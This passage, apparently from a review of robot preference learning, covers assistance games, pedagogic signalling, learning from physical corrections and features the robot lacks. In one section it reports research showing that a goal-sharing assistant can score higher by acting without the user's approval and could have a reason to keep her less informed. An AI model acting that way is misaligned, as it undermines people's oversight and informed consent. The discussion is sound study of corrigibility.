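The block task is severe because she has only one move left. In a longer task she could repeat the hint, and a second one of the same strength would take the robot from 0.4 to 0.57. But many household mistakes, such as tipping a cup onto a keyboard, happen in one move and leave no time for a second hint.

### Reading an action as a message

The remedy is for the robot to assume that she chose her block knowing that a robot was watching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build this interpretation in three steps. The robot first imagines a naive robot that makes the inference above and usually, but not always, takes the action it thinks best. Then it imagines a person who picks her block with that naive robot in mind. Finally, it interprets the real person's choice as if she had reasoned the same way.

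In the example, with β = 1 for the naive robot, that robot would answer a side block with another side block 40% of the time. It would answer a top block with a side block 88% of the time. Each correct block scores +1 and each wrong one −1, so the person's expected scores are:

| What she wants | Her block at the side | Her block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

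A person who wants the tall shape should put her block on top, because the naive robot is then much more likely to finish it. A block at the side therefore suggests that she wants the low shape. If she chooses precisely, the real robot's belief in the low shape rises from 0.25 to nearly 1, and the robot adds the second side block.

The imagined robot has to be a little unreliable for this to work. If it always took its best action, both of her moves would score 2 when she wanted the tall shape and 0 when she wanted the low one, so the robot could learn nothing from which move she chose. She also has to be fairly precise. With β = 0.5 for her, the same calculation brings the robot to about 0.55, just enough for it to build the right shape. With β = 1, it reaches only about 0.40, no better than the ceiling.

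Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough if the task meets two conditions:

- Each goal has its own best signals, which are not best for any other goal.
- Sending a signal costs nothing, meaning that the team can still do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

Under these conditions the computation is also quick, because the time it takes grows only in proportion to the number of goals and the number of actions each player has. The first condition requires the person to have at least as many distinct actions as there are goals, which is easy with two shapes but hard with everything she might want in a kitchen. Tasks in which goals share a best signal are left to later work. The second condition can also fail. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues,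 2018) solved cooking games by computer and found that the person's best strategy included moves that were poor in themselves but let the robot infer what she was making.

An earlier cooking simulation in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) suggests how much a robot might gain from interpreting actions this way. A simulated person and robot prepared one of four recipes, and only the person knew which. When the person chose informative actions and the robot expected them, the pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time. When the person acted like an expert working alone and the robot assumed she was doing so, they succeeded 46% of the time. Those figures are for a careful person, with β = 0.2 in the convention used here. For a less careful person, with β = 1, the rates were 29% and 24%. In one case with two recipes, the person waits for a turn, and the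 robot infers that she wants soup because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach.

The person and the robot also need to share a code. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person with a red button and a blue one. Pressing red could mean "fetch the red object" or "fetch the blue object", and either works as long as both sides expect it. People tend to settle on the obvious code without discussion. In the block task, both sides start from how a person would build alone, which makes one code more obvious than the other.

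### Whether people signal on purpose

This remedy depends on people acting as teachers, and they may not. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compare two mistakes a robot might make. It might take a person literally when she is trying to teach it, or assume she is teaching when she is just doing the task.

In one example, a robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass, and it watches a person take the pavement. If she was only trying to get somewhere, her choice is weak evidence that the grass is forbidden, since she might have taken the pavement anyway. But a robot that assumes she is teaching it reasons that if the grass were allowed, she would have walked on it to show this. It therefore firmly concludes that the grass is forbidden.

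Milli and Dragan prove that looking for signals that aren't there is never the better mistake, in any game where person and robot share a payoff. The proof compares three pairs of players:

1. A literal robot does at least as well with a teaching person as with a literal one, because she chooses her actions to help it.
2. With a literal person, a literal robot does at least as well as a signal-seeking one, because it has the right model of her.
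3. So a literal robot with a teaching person does at least as well as a signal-seeking robot with a literal person.

They then tested this on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some safe and some costly. Half the conditions rewarded people only for their own route, and the other half also paid them for how well a later learner did. The robot had to work out from each route which colours were safe. As the theorem predicts, the signal-seeking robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the signal-seeking robot with people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

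Part of the explanation is that not everyone asked to teach does it the way the model expects. The teaching model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixed population, the signal-seeking robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. The signal-seeking robot would still have beaten the literal one, so real people must differ from the model in other ways too. Giving the robot a more accurate model of how people behave didn't help. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict people's actions better but lead to worse guesses about what they want.

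Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a signal-seeking robot responds more to what a person does, and so gives her more control over the outcome, even when its model of her is inaccurate. The block task shows the merits of each side. Suppose the robot is right that people want the low shape a quarter of the time, and suppose they build literally.

- The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right 75% of the time. The people who want the low shape never get it.
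- The signal-seeking robot builds the low shape for everyone who wants it. It also builds it for half of those who want the tall one, because they happened to put their block at the side. It is right 62.5% of the time.

The literal robot makes fewer mistakes on average, but a person it misunderstands has no move that will correct it. A person who is unhappy with the signal-seeking robot can learn to put her block on top. This seems a good reason to accept more errors at first from a robot that one owner will use for years, if she can work out how it interprets her moves. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only with simulated people, so their results don't show whether a real owner would work this out.

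### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

Unlike the person in the cases so far, the user in the file-deletion example from Garber and colleagues doesn't know everything relevant to the decision. An assistant that shares her goal does better by sometimes acting without her approval. The payoffs in the four equally likely cases show why. The assistant knows which column applies, and the user knows which row.

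| User's system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running the code has an average payoff of −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 the average is +2, so she agrees. The overall payoff is 1. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. A user who knows this plan can tell from the question that the code is modern, and the overall payoff rises to 1.75. The whole gain comes from the top left case, in which she would otherwise have refused code that suited her system.

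A robot arm is in a similar position if it can weigh a cup that its owner can't see into. It knows whether there is anything to spill, and she knows what is on the table. The obvious fix is for the robot to tell her what it knows. If the assistant can report the type of code, the user approves only the two matching cases, the payoff rises to 2, and the assistant can always wait for her. More generally, a robot can always defer to a person who knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows.

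Between those extremes, sensible-looking fixes can make the assistant defer to the user less often. In a variant of the example with three system versions, the assistant always asks when the user can see only the first digit of her version number. When she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. A limited channel for messages can have the same effect. In the full version of their paper, Garber and colleagues construct games in which the assistant goes from always waiting to almost never waiting when it is allowed one more possible message. Some of these results hold even if the user ignores what the question implies about the code. Giving her more information can then lower the payoff, so the assistant could have a reason to keep her less informed.

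Garber and colleagues argue that this is a concern even though the assistant's plan by definition gives the user the highest payoff, because a payoff function may leave out part of what people want. An owner may value being asked, for instance, and a score that covers only spilled coffee gives that no weight. The researchers also note that their examples may not be typical of real situations, and that they assume asking doesn't lower the payoff.

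One response is to stop deriving deference from the goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate objectives, in order of priority: waiting for the person's approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. They are weighted so that no amount of success at the task can make up for acting without approval, so the agent waits regardless of what it or the person knows. In the file example, an agent that always waited and couldn't describe the code would give up 0.75 of the expected payoff, but Nayebi's agent can also send messages.

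Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the conditions for corrigibility and still leave the person worse off on average. To guarantee that she benefits, he has to assume that she switches the agent off whenever, given what she knows, she should expect its action to do more harm than stopping. He also lists robot control as unsolved, because his measure of irreversible effects doesn't yet extend to a robot's continuously varying movements.

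## Learning an objective from a physical push

In most of the models so far, the person picks from a short list of actions and the robot has unlimited time to interpret her choice. A push on a real robot arm is a force with a direction and a size. It may last only a second, and the arm is still carrying the cup while the robot works out what the push meant. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method fast enough for a push to change the rest of the same movement. The longer paper by the same four researchers (Losey and colleagues) adds a second way of updating the weights and a second user study.

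### From a force to a new path

The robot starts with a guess at its owner's weights and follows the path that scores best under that guess. While she is pushing, it repeats five steps:

1. It registers the force. The arm yields like a spring, and the robot records how hard her push turns each joint.
2. It bends its planned path in the direction of the force. The bent path is its guess at the path she would like.
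3. It adds up each feature along the bent path and along its own path.
4. It compares the two sets of totals and adjusts its weights.
5. It plans the best path under the new weights, and the spring now pulls the arm towards that path.

The bending in step 2 follows this formula:

person's path = robot's path + μ A⁻¹ U

U is her force at the moment of the push and zero at every other moment, and μ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours. Without those links, only one point would move, as though she wanted the cup to jump sideways and straight back. In the version that Losey and colleagues used, the shift shrinks steadily to zero at both ends of the path. If a push moves the midpoint by 10 centimetres, the points a quarter and three-quarters of the way along move by about 5.

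Step 4 is the learning rule:

θ_new = θ_old + α(Φ(person's path) − Φ(robot's path))

Here θ is the list of weights, Φ is the list of feature totals along a path, and α sets how far one push can move the weights. The weight on a feature rises if her path has more of that feature than the robot's path, and falls if it has less.

The rule comes from a trade-off. The robot looks for weights under which her path beats its own by as much as possible, but it pays a penalty for moving far from its old guess. In symbols, it maximizes

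θ · (Φ(person's path) − Φ(robot's path)) − ‖θ − θ_old‖² / 2α,

and setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the learning rule.

The robot uses the bent path only as evidence and doesn't have to follow it. Losey and colleagues compared this robot with one that adopted the bent path as its new plan, in a simulation where the person wanted coffee kept away from a laptop. The learning robot avoided the laptop by itself after four pushes. The other robot needed more pushes and more effort, because each push changed its path only locally. Learning weights also lets one push affect the robot's behavior elsewhere, so a robot that learns to keep its distance from one obstacle will also give the next one more room.

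In step 5, the robot replans the whole path from the start, including the part it has already covered. Planning from the arm's present position would be quicker, but the path would then always start wherever the owner had pushed the arm, so the arm would never resist her. She needs some resistance to feel where the robot plans to go and whether she has to keep pushing.

### What the shortcuts give up

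Ideally, the robot would plan for everything it might come to believe about the weights and everything she might do next. Losey and colleagues note that the most general version of this problem is an assistance game. For an arm with seven joints and three features, the state has 17 numbers, made up of a position and a speed for each joint and a weight for each feature. Exact planning is far too slow for an arm that has to react within a second, so the method takes several shortcuts.

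| Shortcut | What the robot gives up |
|---|---|
| It plans as though it will learn the true weights a moment from now | It never acts in order to find out what she wants |
| It keeps one best guess at the weights | It can't tell a firm conclusion from a shaky one |
| It plans a single path, not a best action for every situation | It can't learn preferences about timing, such as when to slow down |
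| It takes the bent path as the path she wants | The bending formula, not the person, fills in most of the path |
| It compares her path only with its own | It ignores the other corrections she could have made |
| It treats each push as separate from the rest | It misses pushes that make sense only together |

The first shortcut also has the advantage that the robot doesn't rely on its owner to do part of the work, because it never plans around future pushes.

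Losey and colleagues measured how some of these shortcuts affect performance, using a simulated robot that moved in a flat world and had one unknown weight. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with the ideal path. When the simulated person was noisily rational, normalized regret was 0.62 for the fast method and 0.55 for a slower one that kept full probabilities. Both did much better than a robot that learned nothing. But the slower method also used the first shortcut, so the comparison doesn't measure how much reward a robot loses by never trying to find out what the person wants.

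Keeping a single guess also removes the incentive to defer that made the assistance game attractive. In the off-switch game, a robot defers because it is unsure, but this robot doesn't track how unsure it is, so it yields and learns only because engineers built it to. An owner can still teach it to take into account a feature it currently ignores, provided that the feature is on its list, because the learning rule can raise a weight from zero, whereas a probability of zero can never rise.

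### Which part of the push to learn from

Suppose the arm is carrying a cup too high above the table, and the owner pulls it down. Her pull also twists the wrist a little, so the cup tips. The robot has two features, "close to table" and "cup upright", and its weights are (0, 1): it cares about tilting and not at all about height. The pull changes the feature totals by +0.5 and −0.3. With α = 1, the learning rule gives

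(0, 1) + (0.5, −0.3) = (0.5, 0.7).

The robot has learned that she wants the cup lower, but it has also learned to care less about tilting.

Losey and colleagues therefore tried a second rule, which assumes that a person means to change only one feature at any moment. In principle, the robot should work out how changing each weight would change its best path, then pick the weight that best explains the pull. That takes too long, so they assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot then finds the feature that changed most and updates only that feature's weight. The features must be on comparable scales for this comparison to be fair. In the example, the new weights are (0.5, 1).

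| | Weight on "close to table" | Weight on "cup upright" | Score of the low, tilted path compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 0 | 1 | −0.30 |
| After updating every weight | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.04 |
| After updating one weight | 0.5 | 1 | −0.05 |

Under the first rule, the robot now slightly prefers the low, tilted path to its old one, so it will tip the cup if the arm can't get lower otherwise. Under the second rule, the penalty for tilting still outweighs the benefit of the lower height, so the robot will go lower only if it can keep the cup steadier than her pull did. Repetition makes the first rule's error worse. After four identical pulls, the weight on "cup upright" would fall to −0.2, and the robot would start tilting the cup on purpose. A real owner would notice before then, but she would have to make an extra correction, twisting the cup back, to undo the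 effect of an earlier one.

The second rule updates the wrong weight when the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If the pull had lowered the cup by 0.3 and tilted it by 0.5, the robot would have updated only "cup upright". Its weights would have become (0, 0.5), so it would have learned nothing about height and halved the weight on keeping the cup upright. Updating every weight would at least have given (0.3, 0.5).

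In simulation, the two rules performed identically when the person made no mistakes. Losey and colleagues then simulated someone who kept accidentally pulling the cup towards her body while trying to lower it. She had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 moments per task when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated only one.

### Testing the method with people

Losey and colleagues ran two user studies with a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup. In the first, ten people compared the learning arm with one that sprang back to its original path after each push. Their three tasks were to correct the arm when it tilted the cup, carried it too high or passed over a laptop. Each movement took 15 seconds. People tried each task twice with each arm and were told to use as little force as they could.

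With the learning arm, people pushed less hard and for less time, and the cup's path was closer to the right one. All three differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. On a seven-point scale, people rated the learning arm 5.10 for how well it understood what they wanted, and the other arm 1.70. For how collaborative the arms were, they gave ratings of 4.80 and 1.80.

Participants didn't find the learning arm more predictable. They rated it 4.70 and the other arm 4.90 on how easy it was to anticipate the arm's response, and neither this question nor a second one about surprise showed a significant difference. One participant said that a hard enough push seemed to switch the arm into another mode, in which it did things correctly. Unpredictability is a weakness in a robot that people are supposed to teach, because someone who can't foresee the effect of a push can't choose pushes well.

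The second study compared the two update rules on two tasks, with twelve participants. In the first task, the arm carried the cup too high but at the correct angle. In the second, both the height and the angle were wrong. Participants knew which rule the arm was using.

- When both features were wrong, updating one weight at a time gave final weights closer to the right ones.
- When only the height was wrong, there was no significant difference in the overall accuracy of the weights. The single-feature rule kept the cup's angle closer to correct, but it did worse on height, the one thing people were trying to fix.
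- In both tasks, the single-feature rule moved weights in the wrong direction less often.
- The amount of force and the time people spent pushing were about the same under both rules.

The poor result on height fits the weakness in the worked example. Whenever a pull tilted the cup more than lowered it, the robot learned nothing about height at that moment. Participants still rated the single-feature rule as better at learning what they meant and said they had less to undo, but they felt no more successful at teaching the task.

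Both studies were small, and all but one of the participants had technical backgrounds. The researchers also chose the right behaviour themselves and showed it to people before each task, since they had no other way to score the robot. The results show that people can teach a robot a goal by pushing it when it has two or three features that they understand. The studies didn't test the harder case, in which the robot has to learn what an owner privately wants and has a longer list of less obvious features.

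### Pushes that make sense only together

Some mistakes take more than one push to fix. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards the wrong end of a table. A person can attend to only one arm at a time. If she pushes the first arm towards the right place, she squeezes or stretches the bag, and she then has to push the second arm the same way to restore the bag's shape. A robot that interprets the first push separately from the second will conclude that she doesn't care about the bag.

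If the robot instead waits until she has finished and learns from the final path, it can't improve during the task, and the path may still mislead it. Because she moved one arm at a time, the robot may keep the right distance from an obstacle on some stretches of the path and hold the bag correctly on others, but never do both at once.

Li and colleagues have the robot score the whole sequence of pushes under each set of weights that it considers possible. The score D adds up the reward of the path after each push, with recent pushes counting more, and subtracts the effort she spent. The robot then compares that score with D*, the best score that any sequence of the same number of pushes could have reached under the same weights:

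P(pushes | θ) ≈ exp(D(pushes, θ) − D*(θ))

This comparison accounts for damage that she couldn't avoid. If even the best sequence for someone who cares about the bag would squeeze it for a moment, then a brief squeeze is weak evidence that she doesn't care. Finding D* is slow because a computer has to search over both when to push and how hard. It does this in advance for each candidate set of weights and stores the answers, so the robot can update while she is still correcting it. But the robot can then choose only among those candidates, and it needs to know its starting path beforehand.

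Nine people corrected the two arms in five rounds each, and the robot had to pick their goal from three candidates.

| What the robot learned from | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| The sequence of pushes | 82% |
| The final path only | 53% |
| Each push separately | 31% |

A robot that treated the pushes separately did no better than chance, which was one in three. It sometimes favoured the right answer at first, then moved away from it as more pushes came in. The final path did better in a simpler test, in which 15 people steered simulated robots in a web browser. With one robot to correct, people could fix nearly everything, so the final path was about as informative as the full sequence. With two robots, it was much less informative than the full sequence.

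### Adding demonstrations and rankings

A push is good for adjusting part of a movement but is a slow way to teach a whole task. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey let a person first guide the arm through complete demonstrations, then correct parts of its movement, then rank its attempts. They replace the weighted sum of features with a neural network that scores each state of the robot and its surroundings, so nobody has to list the features in advance.

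The network learns entirely from comparisons in which one path should score higher than another:

- A demonstration should score higher than slightly distorted copies of itself, which the computer generates.
- The stretch of path that a person corrected should score higher than the stretch it replaced, and higher than distorted copies of the correction.
- In a ranking, the path the person prefers should score higher than the other one.

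The noisily rational formula, with β = 1, turns the network's total scores for two paths into a prediction of which one a person will prefer. The robot trains three such networks. To get more information, it shows the person two paths for which the networks make confident but conflicting predictions and asks which is better.

Training with the distorted copies relies on the strong assumption that a person prefers her correction to every similar path. Someone who pulls a cup lower has shown only that she prefers the new path to the old one. If she tipped the cup by accident, some of the distorted copies will be more level than her correction, but training will still lower their scores.

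In simulation, a robot that received two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings did better than robots that received six inputs of one kind or a mixture of two kinds. It did about as well as a method that used the formula of Jeon and colleagues and knew all the relevant features from the start.

Mehta and Losey then tested the method with 15 people, five for each of three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping the arm away from the person, and scooping and pouring. The method had the lowest average regret on all three tasks, but its lead over a form of behaviour cloning was statistically significant only on the second. People rated it the best learner and preferred it to two slower methods, which took over 15 minutes to teach and train, compared with about 10 for this one.

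Known features still help when a designer has the right ones. In another set of simulations, each robot received 20 inputs. When the robots knew every relevant feature, two feature-based methods did at least as well as the neural network, and both beat it at keeping a cup upright. The network had to learn from the data which features mattered. The network did better in most tests where a push concerned something that no known feature could explain.

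Training the network is also slower than adjusting a few weights. It retrains between attempts, so a push has no effect on what it has learned until the next attempt. Because the network can learn any reward, it can also learn a dangerous one. Mehta and Losey say they can't guarantee safe movements unless designers add fixed limits, such as limits on speed or where the arm may go.

### What the timing of a push adds

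All of these methods learn from how the person moves the arm, but they make little use of the several seconds she waited before stepping in. Recent work has looked for information in that timing, and in doing so has tested the model of the person that the methods rely on.

Losey and colleagues' model assumes that people balance a better path against the effort of pushing, and a later study supports this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise an arm and found that the corrections on which people spent more effort were also more precise. The model does less well at predicting when people will step in. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used 3,585 corrections from 120 people, who watched an arm drop shapes into holes of the matching colour.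 They trained a neural network to predict whether and when people would intervene. It predicted better from seven measures of the arm's motion, such as whether the arm was heading straight for the right hole, than from the usual noisily rational measure alone, which here tracked how inefficient the arm's route was becoming.

Those predictions can help a robot work out where the person wants the shape to go. For each possible location, the network estimates when someone with that goal would have intervened. The robot treats a location as more likely if the estimate fits when she actually intervened, and combines this timing with where she grasped the gripper and which way she first moved it. Using the timing and the initial grasp and movement together located the goal more accurately than using either alone, before she had finished the correction. A robot could use this to start helping her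 as soon as she grasps the gripper.

The benefit of using timing disappeared when the researchers included corrections from the last tenth of the movement, because by then the gripper was usually close enough to the goal that its position was enough to infer it. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, since people tended to release the gripper almost exactly where they wanted it. Timing might matter more in a task that involves more than reaching the right location, because the release point would reveal less, but nobody has tested that yet.

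Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, also use the robot's behaviour before a correction as training data. The method assumes that the person thought this behaviour was getting steadily worse until she stepped in, so each moment before the push should score slightly higher than the next. After the push, her path should score higher than the one the robot had planned. The method learns from 876 real corrections, and one test measures the error in the robot's estimate of the goal's location.

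| Comparisons the robot learned from | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| Her path and the planned path, each as a whole | 0.70 |
| Her path and the planned path, at 30 matching points | 0.07 |
| Each moment before the push and the next | 0.16 |

Losey and colleagues compare whole paths, which discards much of the information in a correction. The moments before the push were less useful for inferring the goal than the point-by-point comparison, but more useful for predicting the next correction. A robot using those moments estimated the time until a person would intervene with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 seconds for the point-by-point method. A robot that used both sources did well on both tests, including with people whose corrections it had never seen.

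When the same experiments used point-by-point comparisons, a weighted sum of features had a mismatch of 1.57, while a small neural network with the same features had a mismatch of 0.07. These features describe the arm's motion relative to a goal, so the gap may be smaller for a feature like a cup's height. Wang and Fitzgerald tested the learned scores only on recorded data and have not yet used them to steer a robot.

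### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Better timing and finer comparisons don't settle which effect of a push the person intended. When the owner drags the arm away from her laptop, she also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its route and changes its posture. Any of these could be the reason for the push. Under the single-feature rule, the robot guesses that she intended the largest change.

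Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose letting the person change the scene instead of the robot's movement. The robot replays the same movement while she moves objects in a virtual copy of the room, until the movement becomes acceptable. If she slides the laptop out of the way, the arm's route length and posture haven't changed, so the robot can attribute her edit only to the laptop. In their best-performing version, the robot describes each object by its position relative to the gripper. Moving the laptop to the left then looks the same as moving the gripper to the right, and the robot can learn from either kind of correction.

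To test this, the researchers put a harmless cup next to the laptop. When the robot learned from movements of the arm, every model learned to avoid the area where the two objects had stood, and none learned that the laptop was the reason. When the robot learned from edits that moved the laptop away, the model that used relative positions learned to avoid the laptop itself. Two models with a more flexible neural network also responded to the edits, but they kept the arm away from far too much of the table.

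The flexible networks did better at learning a rule that depends on what the arm is carrying. They received examples in which the arm moved away from the laptop with an open cup, and others in which a closed cup made every position equally acceptable. They learned almost perfectly that the laptop doesn't matter when the cup is closed.

Ngui and colleagues made all the example corrections themselves and have not yet studied which kind of correction people would naturally choose. An owner who sees a robot carrying coffee over her keyboard will probably grab its arm first, so scene edits seem better suited to a later teaching session than to the moment of the mistake.

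## Corrections about something the robot does not represent

When a robot scores its movements with a list of features, a push can change only the weights of those features. An owner who pushes the arm away from her laptop can't teach it to avoid laptops if "distance to the laptop" isn't on the list. A robot with missing features can also treat sensible orders as mistakes, as the obedience simulations showed. A push may also teach the robot something the owner never meant.

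### How a push teaches the wrong lesson

Suppose the coffee robot has two features, the length of its route and how close the cup stays to the table. The weight on length is −1, so the robot prefers short routes, and the weight on closeness is 0. Its owner pushes the arm sideways, off the laptop. The new path is half a metre longer, and because her hand also presses down a little, the closeness score rises by 0.2. With α = 1, the standard learning rule changes the weights to −0.5 and 0.2.

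The robot has learned that she minds long routes less than it had estimated and that she likes the cup low. Neither lesson gives it a reason to go around the laptop, so on the next trip it takes the same straight route and carries the coffee closer to the keyboard.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case. A woman pushes a robot arm away from her body, but the robot has no feature for its distance from people. Her push also changes the arm's distance from the table, so the robot learns to move closer to the table.

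Giving the robot probabilities over several goals doesn't solve this, because it only compares the goals with one another and doesn't check whether they are all wrong. Suppose it considers two goals equally likely, and the person's push had a probability of 0.001 under the first and 0.003 under the second. The robot becomes 75% sure of the second goal, although the push was very unlikely under both.

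### Checking whether any known goal explains the push

Bobu and colleagues have the robot look at how efficiently the person pushed. People would rather not push harder than they have to, so someone who wants the cup lower should push more or less straight down. If the person pushed mostly sideways and the cup happened to drop a little, they probably wanted something else.

The robot measures how her push changed each feature, then works out the weakest push that would have had the same effect. In a longer paper from 2020, Bobu and colleagues write the resulting estimate as

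β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here u is her push, u* is the weakest equivalent push, k is the number of separate forces that make up a push, and λ sets how much effort matters to her. A higher β means less noise, as elsewhere in their work. The estimate is lower the more effort she wasted.

For example, take a robot whose only feature is the cup's height, and pushes with just two components, down and sideways. With k = 2 and λ = 1:

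| Her push | Effort she spent (‖u‖²) | Least effort for the same change in height (‖u*‖²) | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 down, 0.5 sideways | 9.25 | 9 | 4 |
| 1 down, 3 sideways | 10 | 1 | 0.11 |

To find out which values of β̂ indicate that a robot lacks the feature a person is correcting, the researchers asked 12 people to correct a real robot arm as it carried a cup. Each correction was about the cup's angle or its distance from the table or the person. The researchers then calculated β̂ from the recordings with different sets of features, so the robot's features could explain a push in one run but not in another. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the right feature. When it didn't, β̂ stayed close to zero, but the pushes still changed the known features enough to mislead a robot that learned from every push.

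These recordings let the robot turn β̂ into a number w between 0 and 1, the probability that a push is about something on its list. The learning rule becomes

θ_new = θ_old + αw(Φ(person's path) − Φ(robot's path)),

with

w = p₁q₁ / (p₁q₁ + p₀q₀).

Given β̂, p₁ is the probability that the known features explain the push, and p₀ is the probability that they don't. The terms q₁ and q₀ measure how well each possibility accounts for the feature changes she produced. When w = 1, this is the standard rule, and when w = 0, the robot learns nothing. With w = 0.1, the sideways push in the coffee example would move the weight on length only from −1 to −0.95.

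The researchers then tested the rule while the arm was learning, with 12 people and four tasks. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in one task of each pair. When the feature was missing, the cautious robot ended up significantly closer to the right behaviour than a robot using the standard rule. When the feature was present, the two did equally well, so the caution didn't slow ordinary learning. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the cautious robot, but they didn't rate it as better at understanding or completing the task. That makes sense, since a robot that ignores a push its features can't account for still hasn't learned what the person wanted.

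Bobu and colleagues suggest different responses for different settings. A robot that is handling an object with someone could stop and ask what the person means. One that gets only occasional corrections could dismiss those it can't explain and carry on. Dismissing them is a poor long-term habit for a robot that people need to be able to correct, because the robot may have the most to learn from the corrections it can't explain.

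### When a wrong goal fits well

The efficiency check fails if a known feature changes along with the missing one. Bobu and colleagues found this when they applied the same idea to full demonstrations. They asked 12 people to guide an arm from a shelf to a table while keeping a cup of coffee away from their own bodies. The robot represented efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop, but not distance from people.

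From one starting position, the robot correctly found that none of its goals explained the demonstrations. From another, some people who steered the robot around themselves also kept it well clear of the laptop. Given one of those demonstrations, the robot was highly confident that the person wanted it to avoid the laptop. Pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence, because other people had steered it straight past the laptop, but avoiding the laptop was still the most likely explanation. A robot in a home might see only demonstrations that avoid both the person and the laptop, and it would then behave well until somebody moved the laptop.

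The robot can also misjudge a good demonstration. Its table feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every moment, so the ideal path dropped straight to the tabletop and stayed there. People lowered the cup gradually, which looked careless by that measure. The robot had the right feature but couldn't clearly identify the goal from a single demonstration, though it could from all 12. More generally, the method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people act.

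Giving the robot a richer set of possible goals makes misunderstandings harder to detect. If the robot uses only three features, many corrections will fit none of the goals it can represent, but if it uses a flexible neural network, almost any single correction will fit some goal. The robot then needs many varied corrections before it can rule out the wrong goals.

### Teaching the missing feature by hand

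Once a robot has noticed that it doesn't understand a push, it can ask for help. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, have it ask for *feature traces*. To give one, the person places the arm where the missing feature is strongest, such as directly above the laptop, and moves it steadily to where the feature no longer matters to her. The process runs as follows:

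1. The owner pushes the arm, and the robot estimates β̂.
2. If β̂ is below a threshold, the robot asks her for several feature traces.
3. It trains a small neural network to give every position of the arm a value between 0 and 1, with higher values earlier in each trace.
4. It adds the network's output to its list of features, with a weight of zero.
5. It returns to her original push and updates its weights with the longer list.

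The last step lets the robot learn what she meant to correct with her push. Each trace provides many comparisons, because every earlier position should score higher than every later one. A trace with 39 recorded positions, the average length in the experiments, provides 741 comparisons. Ten such traces provide 7,410, and another 90 teach the network that all the starting points should score about the same, as should all the end points. Because people's hands wander, the training treats each comparison as a noisily rational choice with β = 1.

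Someone who knew the method taught a real robot arm six features, including keeping the cup upright, staying away from a laptop and giving a person more room in front than at the side. The researchers checked the results at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from any trace. Ten traces were enough for most features, but for the feature that discouraged passing between two objects, the network learned only the rough shape.

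In three tasks with one missing feature each, Bobu and colleagues found that traces gave more accurate rewards than training a network to infer the whole reward function from complete demonstrations, whatever the amount of data. A demonstration stays on good paths, so it doesn't show the arm hovering over the laptop. It also mixes together what matters and how much each thing matters. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a 2022 journal article, separates these two further. In its version for demonstrations, a person teaches the robot every feature before showing it how to combine them.

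Twelve people who were new to the method also taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor. Their features were somewhat worse than an expert's but far better than chance, and the rewards built on them still beat those learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. However, the researchers had told these people which features to teach. An owner who has just grabbed the arm may not know exactly what bothered her, and if the feature is comfort, she may not know where to start a trace. Ten traces are also a lot to ask of someone who just wants the robot to finish its task.

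### Three edits from one sentence

The owner can name the missing feature much faster than she can trace it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), by researchers at MIT and New York University, presents FLEX, a system that uses a language model to edit a robot's list of features. The robot uses language to identify which features matter, then learns their weights from demonstrations.

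Suppose the robot already has a feature for its distance from a bowl, and its owner says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX makes up to three edits, in this order:

- It adds a feature. The language model judges whether the current list covers her remark. If not, it names a new feature, here distance to the laptop, and writes the code that calculates it.
- It generalizes features. The model states the purpose of her remark in a sentence or two, then checks whether any feature should apply to more objects. Distance to the laptop becomes distance to electronic devices.
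- It removes features that don't matter. The model considers each feature separately and drops the one about the bowl.

Generalizing comes after adding so that FLEX can widen the new feature immediately. Removal comes last so that the model evaluates the features in their final form.

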